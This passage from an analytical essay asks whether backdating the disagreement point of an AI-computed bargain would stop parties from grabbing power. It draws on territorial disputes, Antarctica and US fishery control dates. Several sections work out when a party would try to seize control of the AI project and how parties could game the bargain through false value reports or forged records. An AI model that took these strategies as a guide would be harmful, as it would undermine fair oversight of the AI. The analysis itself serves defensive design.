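Malaysia kept developing Sipadan after 1969. It published maps from 1979 that showed the islands as its own, and it made them protected areas in 1997, five years before the judgment. Indonesia says it protested each time. Most of this didn't count toward Malaysia's claim because it came after the critical date, but Malaysia faced no penalty for it and kept the tourist trade.

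South Korea has less reason to show restraint on the islands that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute* describes how South Korea keeps strengthening its control there, apparently to make its possession a settled fact, though this is a Japanese foundation's reading of South Korea's motives. Japan has proposed three times that they take the matter to the International Court of Justice. South Korea has refused each time on the ground that there is no dispute to settle, which would also mean there is no critical date. The court can't hear the case unless both states consent, so South Korea can prevent a critical date from ever being applied.

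Even a state that expects to go to court may have reasons to carry on. It can hope, as Britain did, that the judges will choose a late date. If it stops patrolling, its rival may argue that it has given up its claim, whereas patrols that continue as before may still count. Most territorial disputes end in negotiation or don't end at all, in which case the state occupying the territory keeps the fish, the seabed and the military position.

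China's building in the South China Sea shows how weak the restraint can be. China began turning reefs in the Spratly Islands into artificial islands in late 2013, months after the Philippines had started an arbitration against it, in which China refused to take part. In 2016 the tribunal found that the construction had aggravated the dispute, but it had no power to decide who owned the reefs or to remove what China had built. China still has the runways it built there.

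### Bases in Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. Before the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, those three were building rival bases, and in 1952 Argentine personnel fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to territory, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Existing claims stay as they were, but no state has to recognise them.

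Unlike the critical-date rule, Article IV doesn't require a judge to decide why a state built something, because neither a weather station nor a flag-planting exercise affects a state's claim.

No additional country has claimed Antarctic land since, and the three rivals have not fought there, although Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Article IV alone does not explain the peace in Antarctica, because the treaty also bans military bases and lets its members inspect one another's stations.

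States kept building in Antarctica, however. Argentina moved families to its Esperanza base, where a child was born in January 1978, and Chile opened a small village for families in 1984. Neither country needed children there to do research. These moves are hard to explain except as attempts to look like a country with a population in Antarctica, despite Article IV. The governments may have been addressing voters at home or preparing for the treaty to end. The treaty has no expiry date, but a state that doubts it will last has some reason to strengthen its position in case it ends.

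Most new bases belong to countries without claims, so they need a different explanation. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim King George Island, but Brazil, China, Poland, Russia, South Korea and Uruguay also have stations there. The island is relatively easy to reach, so scientists might have chosen it anyway. But under the treaty, a new base can help a country gain a vote on how to run Antarctica, even though it can't support a claim to land. A country that joined later gets a vote only if it does substantial research there, and Article IX gives setting up a station as an example. Poland opened its station in February 1977 and got its vote that July. China opened its first in February 1985 and got its vote in October.

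### Control dates in American fisheries

When regulators limit the total catch without dividing it up, every boat races to land as much as it can before the season closes. One solution is to give each participant a fixed share, or quota, usually based on past catches. But once people hear that quotas are coming, they have a reason to fish harder and buy more boats, which makes the race worse. American fishery councils therefore publish control dates, warning that fishing after a certain day may not count toward a quota.

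Some councils announce a cutoff before the period they want to exclude has properly begun. The notice *Fishery conservation and management*, for example, announced that fishing in Alaska's non-salmon fisheries in 1999 would earn no credit, and it invited comments until February of that year. The council had not yet designed a scheme, but it wanted to keep out people who would enter only to be counted in one.

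The best-documented case concerns Pacific whiting, a fish caught off the US west coast. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016), the National Marine Fisheries Service published a notice in January 2004 that set a control date of 6 November 2003. Anyone who first learned of the date from the notice was already too late to fish for a bigger quota. The quota scheme didn't start until 2011, and by then two companies that had been far more active in later years wanted those years to count.

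In an earlier lawsuit, a district court had sent the decision back because the agency had not properly explained why the cut-off was 2003 for boats and 2004 for processing plants. The agency reconsidered, looked at periods running to 2007 and 2010, and kept its original dates. It argued that if a council kept abandoning its control dates, each new one would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". It also thought it unfair to reward those who had ignored the warning over those who had heeded it. The appeals court upheld the decision.

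The agency had to defend the processors' date, which was an exception. It had not made clear until 2005 that processors could receive quota, and some had invested before the control date in plants that only began operating in 2003 or 2004. The agency also argued that a plant on shore can't move between fisheries as easily as a boat, so an extra year was less likely to encourage speculation.

The agency had already won a similar argument over halibut and sablefish in Alaska. In the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the judges upheld a 1993 rule that gave quota only to people who had owned or leased a working boat in 1988, 1989 or 1990. They thought a later cut-off would have created an "enormous" incentive to invest heavily in the fishery, but they called the case "troubling and difficult". One plaintiff reported fishing for halibut in twelve of the years from 1975 to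 1987 and again in 1992, but had fished for salmon in the three qualifying years and so got no quota. Under the same rule, someone who had last landed halibut in 1988 could get permanent quota.

### How much speculation the dates prevented

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the whiting fishing after the control date was speculative. The agency concedes in the Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013) that it cannot separate speculative fishing from fishing that would have happened anyway.

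It did calculate that counting the most recent years would move 17 per cent of the quota for boats delivering to shore, 18 per cent for boats delivering to processing ships at sea and 3 per cent for plants on shore. These figures are a poor measure of speculation. They include ordinary changes in who was fishing, which would make them too high. But they would also not show a race in which everyone fished harder, because shares stay the same if all the boats double their effort.

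Many people told the agency how the control date had affected their business decisions. Those with long catch records had an obvious interest in saying they had held back. The more persuasive supporters wanted to keep the old dates even though later ones would have given them more quota.

There are also signs that some boats moved into whiting. After 2003, the holders of seven permits reduced their share of other bottom-dwelling fish and increased their share of whiting. A later cut-off for whiting alone would have given them shares for both what they used to catch and what they had switched to. They may have switched only because whiting was more profitable. But a designer who counts some assets as of one date and others as of a later date gives people a reason to move their wealth from the first kind to the second.

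A control date is only a warning, so it can reduce speculation but not eliminate it. Suppose that catching an extra tonne loses a crew $100 but would bring quota worth $400 if that year's catch counted. Catching it pays if the crew thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that regulators will abandon the date. If the quota were worth $10,000, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. The more the quota is worth, the more certain people have to be that the date will hold before it deters them. Khandelwal came closest to measuring this doubt, finding that American farmers planted slightly more when they expected Congress to replace an old cut-off.

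### When a cut-off holds

| Case | Cut-off | Who could enforce it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ligitan and Sipadan | 1969 | A court, with both states' consent | Held, but building continued |
| Antarctica | Start of the treaty | The members themselves | No new claimants, many new bases |
| Halibut and sablefish | End of 1990 | Fisheries agency and courts | Held |
| Whiting boats | November 2003 | Fisheries agency and courts | Held after two lawsuits |
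| Whiting processors | 2003, if it applied to them | Fisheries agency and courts | Set at 2004 |
| American crop subsidies | 1991–95 | Congress | Replaced in 2002 |
| Korean armistice line | November 1951 | The two armies | Lapsed after 30 days |

The fishery dates held best, probably mainly because a quota exists only if the government issues it. In the halibut scheme, every boat needed a permit on board and every buyer had to register. A crew could catch as much as it liked in 1992 and still have no right to fish under the new rules. By contrast, an army on a hill or a coastguard on an island already holds the territory, and a judge's decision to disregard how it got there does not remove it.

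Early warning made the fishery dates easier to defend. The agency could tell the whiting companies that they had known since 2004 that later catches might not count. It could not say the same to the processors, and it gave them another year. The disputing states had less warning, since a court might not settle the critical date until decades after the event.

Who got a share also depended on which records were reliable. The halibut regulators had landing figures for boats but could not easily document what each crew member had earned, so owners and leaseholders received quota and crews did not. Adding another year would have meant resolving more disagreements between the agency's figures and the owners'. If the cut-off had relied on poor records, people would have competed for shares by disputing paperwork instead of by fishing.

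The last condition is that the people in charge don't make a habit of moving their dates. Keeping a date gets harder as it ages, because the law requires the agency to consider who fishes now and who depends on fishing. In the halibut case the government took 379 days over a rule it should have issued within 110, and the judges said the resulting gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness". Twenty years later the same court doubted that catches from 2003 could count as "present participation" in a scheme adopted in 2010. It upheld the date because the agency had other good reasons, but each further year would have brought in more newcomers with real businesses and a fair complaint.

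Some people who had expanded after 2003 got in by buying permits, along with the catch history attached to them. The quota was also tradable, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council and National Marine Fisheries Service expected it to move to the most profitable ports regardless of who received it first (*Reconsideration of Initial Catch Share Allocations*, 2013). Newcomers had to buy what earlier participants had received free, so an old date could decide who got the initial wealth without permanently fixing who did the fishing.

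## Whether a backdated baseline would remove the incentive for AI

If the AI takes the disagreement point from a past date, and everyone is sure it will keep to that date, the parties can no longer change that point. In the 10,000-unit example, where two parties with logarithmic utility hold 10 units each, party 1 could seize 5 units before launch and gain between 2.5 and 2,500 units of the future, depending on the bargaining rule. With a backdated baseline, neither seizure nor sabotage gains it anything from the bargain under any of the rules.

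Backdating also removes a reason not to help a rival. An exchange below *Gains from trade*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the racing model, gives an example. Alice holds a little more than Carol, and someone offers Alice a choice that would make both richer but put Carol ahead. Suppose it would raise Alice from 11 units to 16 and Carol from 10 to 17. If Alice accepted, she would lose one unit of the future under the linear formula for dividing 100, and everything under the rule in Armstrong's essay. The suggested remedy is to set the default point (another name for the disagreement point) before the offer arrives, so that Alice can accept it.

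MinusGix, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects that the choice of default "won't matter too much". That is about right for resources under the equal-sacrifice rule or with linear utility, but not under the equal-gain rule with logarithmic utility.

### Which date

In the discussion below *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Wei Dai's story about Dr. Evil, Alexandros suggested using the date when someone first introduced CEV as the baseline. Yudkowsky dates the information in his paper to May 2004. Nobody could have been preparing to exploit the scheme before anyone had described it. The date when a government or company announces a real scheme would be a worse baseline, because insiders would know about the scheme beforehand.

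Another commenter was unconvinced and asked why, if the AI counts the population of 2000, it is fair to give more weight to the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000. Counting the population of 1900 instead would raise the same objection about the century before. The commenter also asked why Dr. Evil's increase in numbers is less legitimate than all the earlier ones.

The choice of baseline date greatly affects who gains. Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and about an eighth in 2000, while Africa's share rose from roughly 8 to 13 per cent and is now close to a fifth. Counting people as of 1900 instead of 2000 would therefore about double Europe's weight. If the AI counted territory instead of people, a 1900 baseline would include India in Britain's share.

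Any past date, even an unfair one, can deter the parties from accumulating power, as long as they expect it to stand. But they also have to accept the date, and there may be no date that most of them prefer to every other. Suppose three parties divide the future by the equal-gain rule with logarithmic utility, so that their shares are proportional to their holdings on the chosen date.

| Date | A's share | B's share | C's share |
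| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2014 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 2024 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

B and C prefer 2014 to 2004, A and C prefer 2024 to 2014, and A and B prefer 2004 to 2024. Whichever date the designers pick, two of the three parties want to replace it with another. Averaging the three dates would give each party a third, but then the parties could argue about which years to include in the average. A date with some independent justification, such as when the idea was published, would at least give them a reason to stop arguing.

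### Earlier conquests and later births

Any cut-off accepts whatever people did before it. Gunnar_Zarncke tried to distinguish Dr. Evil from earlier winners by intent, since Dr. Evil made his copies to change the result. Jiro replied that moral theories usually count the survivors of a mass murder and ignore the people who would otherwise have existed. For example, nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to the count because Rome destroyed Carthage. Jiro asked why a population increased by mass copying should be less acceptable than one reduced by mass murder.

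Gunnar_Zarncke answered that the Romans were not trying to manipulate CEV, and that people collectively forgive such crimes after long enough. The first point is a good defence of a 2004 date as a deterrent, because no penalty can now discourage the Romans. But it doesn't answer the objection of people whose families lost land or lives a generation before the cut-off, who have the strongest reason to oppose that date. The second point is worse, since it implies that conquest should go unpenalised once enough time has passed.

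A backdated head count also needs a rule for people born after the date. More than a third of the people alive today were born after May 2004. Blueberry suggested starting with people born before about 2005 and letting their extrapolated volition decide whom to add. The argument is that the AI can add people later, but if it starts by including ten trillion copies, they will outvote any attempt to remove them. NancyLebovitz objected to the proposal's counting only adults, because children may know things about what children need that adults have mostly forgotten. Blueberry thought the extrapolation would restore those memories.

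Gunnar_Zarncke compares the problem to an inheritance, which suggests a gentler solution. Under a simple will, children born after the ancestor's death share their parent's portion instead of getting their own. If the AI did the same, everyone alive at launch would have some weight, but Dr. Evil's copies would divide his single portion a trillion ways. People from large families would also count for less than only children, which many of them would consider unfair.

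Backdating the baseline to 2004 would not by itself remove the incentive to kill, although Alexandros thought it would deal with killing as well as copying. If the AI takes the 2004 population and leaves out everyone who has died since, a faction can still raise its share by killing other people in that population. To prevent this, the weight of the dead has to pass to somebody, perhaps their heirs or the rest of their group. If the killers leave no survivors in the group, the AI would have to work out what the victims wanted from whatever records remain.

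### Whether the date would stand

A party that has grown stronger since the cut-off date would benefit from a later one. Suppose each party held 10 units on the cut-off date, and party 1 has since taken nine of party 2's. Party 1 refuses to let the launch go ahead unless the AI uses present holdings, 19 and 1, as the baseline. Party 1 gets a larger share if party 2 gives in, and keeps its 19 units if the talks collapse. The last column shows the highest risk of collapse at which this demand is worthwhile for party 1, assuming logarithmic utility.

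| Bargaining rule | Share if the date stands | Share if the date moves | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-gain | 5,000 | 9,500 | 10.3% |
| Nash | 5,000 | 5,916 | 2.9% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5,000 | 5,667 | 2.2% |
| Equal-sacrifice | 5,000 | 5,004.5 | 0.02% |

Under the Nash rule, for example, the risk r at which party 1 is indifferent satisfies (1 − r) ln 5,916 + r ln 19 = ln 5,000. These risks are small because 19 units is a terrible result for someone who could have had 5,000. Even a small chance that party 2 will refuse therefore makes the demand a bad bet.

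*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a principle that would justify such a refusal. An agent should do worse than the result it considers fair only if its opponent does worse too. If party 2 considers the original date fair, it could follow this principle by refusing at random, slightly more than 2.9 per cent of the time under the Nash rule. Party 1 would then do worse on average by asking for the later date than by accepting the original one.

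But party 2 now has only 1 unit, and if it refuses and the talks collapse, it keeps that unit instead of getting 4,084. Once party 1 has made the demand, party 2 will want to give in, and party 1 knows this. The prospect of refusal deters party 1 only if party 2 committed to refusing beforehand or someone else is responsible for the decision.

The designers could take on that responsibility by building an AI that will not run with any other date. They would then be in a similar position to the American fishery regulators, except that the regulators had courts and a coastguard to enforce their rules. A strong enough party could force the designers to build a second AI that uses a different date, or offer them a share of its gains for doing so.

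Parties still have a reason to accumulate power if they think the baseline date might move. If they see a one-in-five chance that the AI will use launch-day holdings instead, their incentive to seize 5 units under the equal-gain rule is a fifth of what it would be with no bargain coming. Under the Nash rule, it is about 3.5 per cent of that level. A rule that responds weakly to the disagreement point is therefore useful even with a backdated baseline, because the date might not hold.

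These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If everyone trusts that the date won't change, they have less reason to grab power, so holdings change less and fewer parties have much to gain from a later date. If they doubt it, those who successfully grab power will most want to move the date, and they will have more power to move it. The designers' reputation for keeping their word might therefore affect how much power people grab more than their choice of year does.

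### Whether the strong would consent

Suppose party 1 has seized all 20 units. A baseline backdated to when each party held 10 would give it 5,000 of the 10,000 units. It might resent getting no credit for its conquests, but 5,000 is 250 times the 20 it would keep by refusing. Party 1 may make empty threats or press for a later date, but it has no reason to prefer going without a bargain.

This depends on the future being worth far more than anything the parties can hold without a deal. *Gains from trade* gives an example where it isn't. The New Republic, which rules a galaxy, meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If a bargain gave their preferences equal weight, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to satisfying the slug. Armstrong points out that the powerful party would not accept this. Even if the Republic had once been no richer than the slug, backdating the baseline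 to that time wouldn't help, because the Republic would still have to give up half a galaxy in return for half a leaf.

Anyone about to control the AI is in much the same position as the Republic. Because a backdated baseline fixes the shares, the earlier thresholds for seizing the project still apply. For example, a party with logarithmic utility that expects 5,000 units needs a 92 per cent chance of success.

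The threshold is lower for a party that was weak on the chosen date. If the parties held 1 and 19 units then, the equal-gain rule gives the first party only 500 units of the future. With logarithmic utility, that party will try to take everything if its chance of success is above 67 per cent. The Nash rule gives it 4,084 units, which raises the threshold to 90 per cent. Combining an old date with the equal-gain rule is therefore dangerous when a party has gained much power since then, because the party offered the least may now be the most able to take everything.

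A designer could keep the backdated shares for everyone except a party that would otherwise refuse, and give that party just enough to make it accept, much as the deal-me-out rule does. A party with logarithmic utility and a 95 per cent chance of taking the AI would need about 6,310 units. If two parties held equal amounts on the chosen date, one whose chance is well below 92 per cent gains nothing from small improvements. Above that level, each extra percentage point raises its share by almost 10 per cent, so the concession that keeps a leader in the bargain also gives it a reason to get closer to taking over.

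Backdating does more to discourage parties from seizing resources than from seizing control of the AI project. Computing power blurs this distinction. A party that seizes a rival's data centres after the cut-off date gets no credit for them in the baseline, but it can use them to build its own AI. Backdating does not reduce this incentive, which would exist even without a bargain.

### False reports about values

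Fixing the disagreement point does not stop a party from lying about what it wants. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that a party who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select any outcome that is better for everyone than the disagreement point. The party does this by reporting that every other such outcome is worse for it than the disagreement point.

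Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the disagreement point is worth 0 to both parties.

| Outcome | True value to party 1 | True value to party 2 | Value party 1 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours party 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| Favours party 2 | 3 | 9 | −10 |

With honest reports, the Nash rule picks the even outcome, where the product of the gains is 36. After party 1's lie, the AI believes that party 1 would reject both other outcomes, so it picks the first, and party 1 actually gets 9 instead of 6. Party 1 has to exaggerate a lot, because a milder lie might lead the AI to pick a lottery between outcomes.

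If party 2 tells the matching lie, the AI finds no outcome or lottery that both would accept, and both get 0. Armstrong notes that this is the usual result when both sides lie, unless one outcome is best for everyone. He leaves open whether small lies have only small effects, and whether lying still benefits a party that doesn't know the others' preferences.

An AI that could infer people's values from their behaviour would be much harder to fool, so this may be less of a problem for a computed bargain than for human negotiators. But the AI would still have to respond to real changes in values. A commenter on *Gains from trade* pointed out that under Armstrong's bargaining rule, parties would benefit from changing themselves to care very little about anything they didn't expect to control. The rule rescales each party's utility so that its largest possible gain counts as 1. If a party sees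 little to gain from controlling what others have, the rescaling gives more weight to everything else it cares about.

If the AI uses a list of people from 2004 but measures their values at launch, a movement can still increase its influence by persuading people on the list to adopt its values. The designers could instead use everyone's values as of 2004, but the AI would then have to reconstruct what billions of people wanted at that time, and it would ignore any sincere changes of mind since.

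### Changing what is possible

The parties can also change which outcomes are feasible. Suppose each held 10 units on the chosen date, and party 1 later makes half of the future's resources permanently unusable by party 2, perhaps by installing machinery that only party 1 can control. An even split is still possible, because party 2 can have the other half. Party 1 has removed only the outcomes in which party 2 gets more than 5,000 units, which no rule was going to choose. Party 1's share changes as follows.

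| Bargaining rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-gain | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nash | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5,000 | 6,570 |
| Equal-sacrifice | 5,000 | 6,664 |

The change doesn't affect the Nash rule's result because one of the rule's axioms requires that removing unchosen options make no difference. The equal-gain rule's result also stays the same because it depends only on gains over the disagreement point. The other two rules use each party's best possible outcome, and party 1 has halved party 2's. This nearly reverses the ranking of the rules by how strongly they discourage arming. Under equal sacrifice, a theft of 5 units barely changes the result, but halving party 2's best possible outcome brings party 1 an extra 1,664.

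With a launch-day baseline, a designer has good reason to choose equal sacrifice. If the baseline is securely in the past, the Nash rule looks better, because the parties can no longer affect the disagreement point but may still affect what is feasible. A designer who doubts that the baseline date will be kept has to guess which kind of manipulation is more likely. People already know how to seize a few units of present resources, whereas controlling half of the far future before launch might be nearly as hard as building the AI.

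If the parties were unequal on the chosen date, they would have a reason to lobby the designers over which rule to use. A party that held 15 units then, against a rival's 5, would get almost 2,500 more units under the equal-gain rule than under equal sacrifice. Publishing the rule along with the date would limit this lobbying, provided that neither changed afterwards.

### Reconstructing what the parties had

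To use a past date, the AI has to know what the parties would have got without an agreement at that time. This disagreement point depends on how a conflict would have gone, as well as on what each party owned. For a 2004 baseline, the AI would have to estimate the outcome of a contest over advanced AI that began with the armies, companies and computers of that year.

Some of today's most important parties did not exist on the chosen date. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither company would have held anything. Under the Nash and equal-gain rules with logarithmic utility, a party that held almost nothing on that date gets a small share, but these companies might be able to stop the launch or carry out their own. Counting individuals instead of organisations would avoid the problem, but the companies' leaders might not consider an ordinary person's share enough.

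If records were poor, the parties could also compete over the evidence of what each had held. Suppose each party actually held 10 units, but party 1 can produce convincing evidence that it held 11. Its share then rises by about 238 units under the equal-gain rule and 33 under Nash. Forging a document or destroying a rival's archive may take much less effort than seizing territory. Armstrong's rule maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities, so if both parties have linear utility, the one with the larger recorded holding gets the entire future. A record showing 10.01 units against 10 would win that party all 10,000 units.

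Recent dates usually have better records, and more of the people concerned are alive to correct them. But a recent date also includes more of the grabbing that backdating is supposed to exclude. A designer might do best to choose the latest date when hardly anyone was acting in anticipation of a bargain, even if an earlier one seems fairer. For now, that date could be very recent, since nobody has announced a computed bargain and there is no evidence that anyone has seized anything to do better in one.

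## Baselines taken from a world in which nobody grabbed

A counterfactual baseline can cancel stolen gains and keep honest ones, whereas a backdated baseline cancels both. To use one, the designer has to decide what counts as grabbing. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about a version of this question, namely whether people's agreement on rules for living together may reflect what some of them could take from the others by force.

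### Starting from the balance of force

Buchanan (1975), in *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, imagines people without laws who divide their effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from each other. Eventually, nobody can gain by changing how they divide their effort unless others change too. Buchanan calls the resulting division of goods the natural distribution. Since everyone would gain if they all put less effort into theft and defence, they have reason to agree to disarm and, later, to recognise each other's property.

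People might agree that everyone keeps what they produce, but a successful thief could refuse. Suppose a farmer grows 10 units of food. A raider could grow 2, but he steals 5 instead. Stealing takes effort worth 1 unit, so he ends up with 4 and the farmer with 5. If both kept only their own crops, the raider would fall from 4 to 2. He will agree to stop if the farmer first hands over 3 units, which leaves the raider with 5 and the farmer with 7. In Buchanan's theory, even slavery can be a contract, in which the weak work for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

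Buchanan wants to explain how rights could emerge among unequal and self-interested people, not to defend the raider. His argument for taking strength into account is practical. In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he argues that people are more likely to obey rules that leave them about where they would expect to be if everyone renegotiated. The raider has reason to break any agreement that leaves him far below what he would expect from renegotiating.

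This argument is weaker if an AI enforces the agreement. Buchanan writes that enforcement might ideally be "mechanically programmed in advance of law violation", though he sees no obvious way to restrain the enforcer. With a reliable enforcer, the raider's willingness to comply would matter only before launch, while he could still prevent the launch.

A more serious problem is that the natural distribution changes once people expect a contract. Schmidt-Trenz (1989), in *The state of nature in the shadow of contract formation*, shows this with two people who each divide 6 units of effort between production, attack and defence. If neither expects a contract, each spends a third or a half of their effort on production and the rest on stealing what the other has made, and ends up with 2 or 3 units of goods. If both expect to divide 12 units by the Nash rule, starting from what they hold, the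 result is different. With linear utility, only the difference between their holdings affects the split, so both put all their effort into attack. They produce nothing, hold nothing and then divide the 12 units evenly.

In the earlier linear example, a bargain halved the reward for building and left the reward for theft unchanged. Schmidt-Trenz's game is an extreme case of what can follow. To avoid such outcomes, a designer could have the AI work out the balance the parties would have reached if nobody had expected a bargain, and use that as the baseline. It would include only the theft that people would have committed anyway.

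### Removing gains made at other people's expense

David Gauthier rejected Buchanan's starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). If someone seizes what Gauthier has made and then proposes a deal, he writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009). Torek's *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994) gives Gauthier's two reasons. The raider's threat to resume raiding is not credible, because resuming would benefit nobody. And making concessions to him would invite others to prey on people as a prelude to bargaining.

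The raider's threat is sometimes credible. If the farmer stops paying, the raider can get 4 by raiding and only 2 by growing his own food, so he will go back to raiding. Gauthier is right only about raiders who would do better by working once both sides had disarmed. His other reason is essentially the argument against a launch-day baseline, and he gave it 18 years before Yudkowsky proposed CEV.

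Gauthier's alternative is a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. It forbids a person to improve his own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than if he had been absent, unless harming the other is necessary to avoid a loss of his own. Someone who dumps waste in a river harms the people downstream but doesn't break the rule, because he would be just as well off if nobody lived there. A raider who steals a farmer's crop does break it, because without the farmer there would be no crop to steal.

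Torek objects that the proviso protects much less than Gauthier thinks. Suppose goods fall from the sky and some land on you. If you had not been there, I could have picked them up from the ground, so taking them doesn't make me better off than I would be without you. Likewise, if you farm a fertile field that I would otherwise have farmed, I may take enough of your crop to make up for having to farm a worse field. The proviso therefore protects what people make much better than what they find. Under a baseline built on the proviso, a company that stole a rival's software would get no credit for it, but one that seized a rival's untouched mineral deposits might.

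The exception for self-defence is also easy to abuse. A party that seized a rival's data centres could claim that the rival was about to attack, and the AI would have to judge whether this was true. The AI would also have to apply the test only to what the parties hold before launch. If it asked how much of the future each party could have had without the other, it might find that each could have had all of it.

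### Rawls on threat advantage

Rawls (1999) rules out Buchanan's kind of starting point in *A Theory of Justice*, remarking that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". People accept principles of justice so that they don't have to settle their claims by force and cunning. A principle that ranks claims by each person's power to coerce others therefore defeats that purpose.

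Rawls takes his example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear from failing to agree, and Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same method would let him play whenever he liked.

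Matthew's advantage comes entirely from the two men's tastes. Neither musician has taken anything from the other, so a baseline that only reversed thefts would not change this result. Rawls concludes that bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point. He provides one by imagining that people choose principles without knowing their own wealth, talents or values. According to *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), Rawls later took equal division as the benchmark for judging whether everyone gains from cooperating. He would still let productive people earn more, as long as this raised the income of the worst off.

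The best reply to Rawls is that he describes what justice requires but gives the strong no self-interested reason to accept it. Ordinary agreements about wages and prices also depend on who can more easily walk away, and few people think those agreements are worthless as a result. But accepting an equal division of the future need not be a sacrifice for the strong. In the earlier 10,000-unit example, they would do far worse without a bargain.

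Having all parties use the same standard may matter more than finding the best one. Koons (1994) argues that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem and criticises Gauthier's choice of baseline on that ground. Designers could help the parties coordinate by announcing a baseline early, though parties that expected to lose by it would still object.

### One theft and three variations

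Suppose A and B each held 10 units, and A then took 5 from B by force. The table shows the fallbacks the AI would use in this case, with A's first, and in cases where A gained its advantage in other ways. The last two columns apply a motive test, under which the AI disregards any change a party made in order to influence the bargain. A backdated baseline would give 10, 10 in every row.

| What A did | Launch-day | Buchanan | Gauthier | Motive test, if A did it for the bargain | Motive test, if A had another reason |
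| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took 5 units that B had made | 15, 5 | 15, 5 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 15, 5 |
| Invented something worth 5 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 | 10, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Honestly persuaded B's donors to give it 5 units instead | 15, 5 | 15, 5 | 15, 5 | 10, 10 | 15, 5 |
| Built a weapon that could destroy 5 of B's units, and never used it | 10, 5 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 5 |

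The Buchanan column rests on the assumption that neither side could profit from further theft. It leaves out the weapon because A would gain nothing by firing it. The launch-day column includes the weapon, on the assumption that the AI treats A's threat as binding. Gauthier's baseline includes the persuasion because A could have won over the same donors even if B had never existed.

Gauthier's baseline removes the reward for theft but keeps a substantial one for invention. In the 10,000-unit example, invention would raise A's share to 6,000 under the equal-gain rule. That is welcome if A invents a vaccine, but the baseline also rewards A for racing to build a more capable AI.

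The motive test can give odd results. A gets no credit for a useful invention if A hoped it would help in the bargain, but gets full credit for conquering B if A only wanted B's oil.

### Ignoring changes made for the bargain

The motive test comes from the discussion below *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. Gunnar_Zarncke first proposed that intentional changes in the number of people should not count, whether they came from cloning, birth control or murder. In response to Jiro's objection about Carthage, he narrowed the proposal so that the AI would ignore only changes that somebody made to influence CEV.

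The narrower rule no longer covers most atrocities, including recent ones. Dr. Evil loses the benefit of his copies, but a dictator who kills a minority out of hatred keeps the larger share his side gets as a result. This is hard to defend as fair, but it makes more sense as a deterrent, because the aim is to remove the extra incentive the bargain creates, and the dictator would have killed those people anyway.

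Many motives are mixed, so the AI would need to ask whether a party would have acted without the prospect of a bargain. Suppose A would lose 4 units by invading and gain oil worth 3. A would not invade for the oil alone, so if it invades after someone announces a bargain, the AI should ignore the gain. If the oil were worth 5, A would have invaded anyway and the gain would count. Similarly, a company that bought 100 data centres but would have bought 80 without the bargain would get credit for 80. If the AI always judged correctly and everyone knew it, the bargain would give nobody a reason to do more than they would have done without it.

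Gunnar_Zarncke compared the problem to an inheritance. An heir who kills another heir after the ancestor has died usually loses his own share. If he does it before the ancestor dies, he still gains unless the will makes an exception. The launch corresponds to the ancestor's death, so the designers would have to write the exception into the AI's instructions before launch.

In the comparison, the killer forfeits his own share, which deters much more strongly than losing only what he gained. Suppose A seizes 5 units to get more from the bargain. If the AI ignores the seizures it detects, A gets 5,000 units if caught and 7,500 under the equal-gain rule if not, so the most A can lose by trying is its effort. If the AI instead halves the share of anyone it catches, A gets 2,500 units if caught and 7,500 if not. With logarithmic utility, A will not try if its chance of being caught is above 37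 per cent. Under the Nash rule, an undetected seizure brings A less, so a 9 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

But a penalty also makes false accusations worthwhile. If the AI gives A's forfeited units to B, B can raise its share to 7,500 by framing A for a seizure that never happened. B would get the same share under the equal-gain rule by actually seizing half of A's holdings. The designers could reduce this temptation by giving forfeited shares to parties that had no part in the accusation.

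### Hiding motives

Parties would hide their motives if the AI considered motives. Chinese refrigerant makers told reporters that they were selling at a loss to win larger quotas, but the quota rules didn't penalise them for it. If the rules had excluded such sales, the firms would probably have attributed the sales to loyal customers and growing demand. Likewise, a government preparing for a computed bargain could describe a new weapon as defensive and keep no record of any other purpose.

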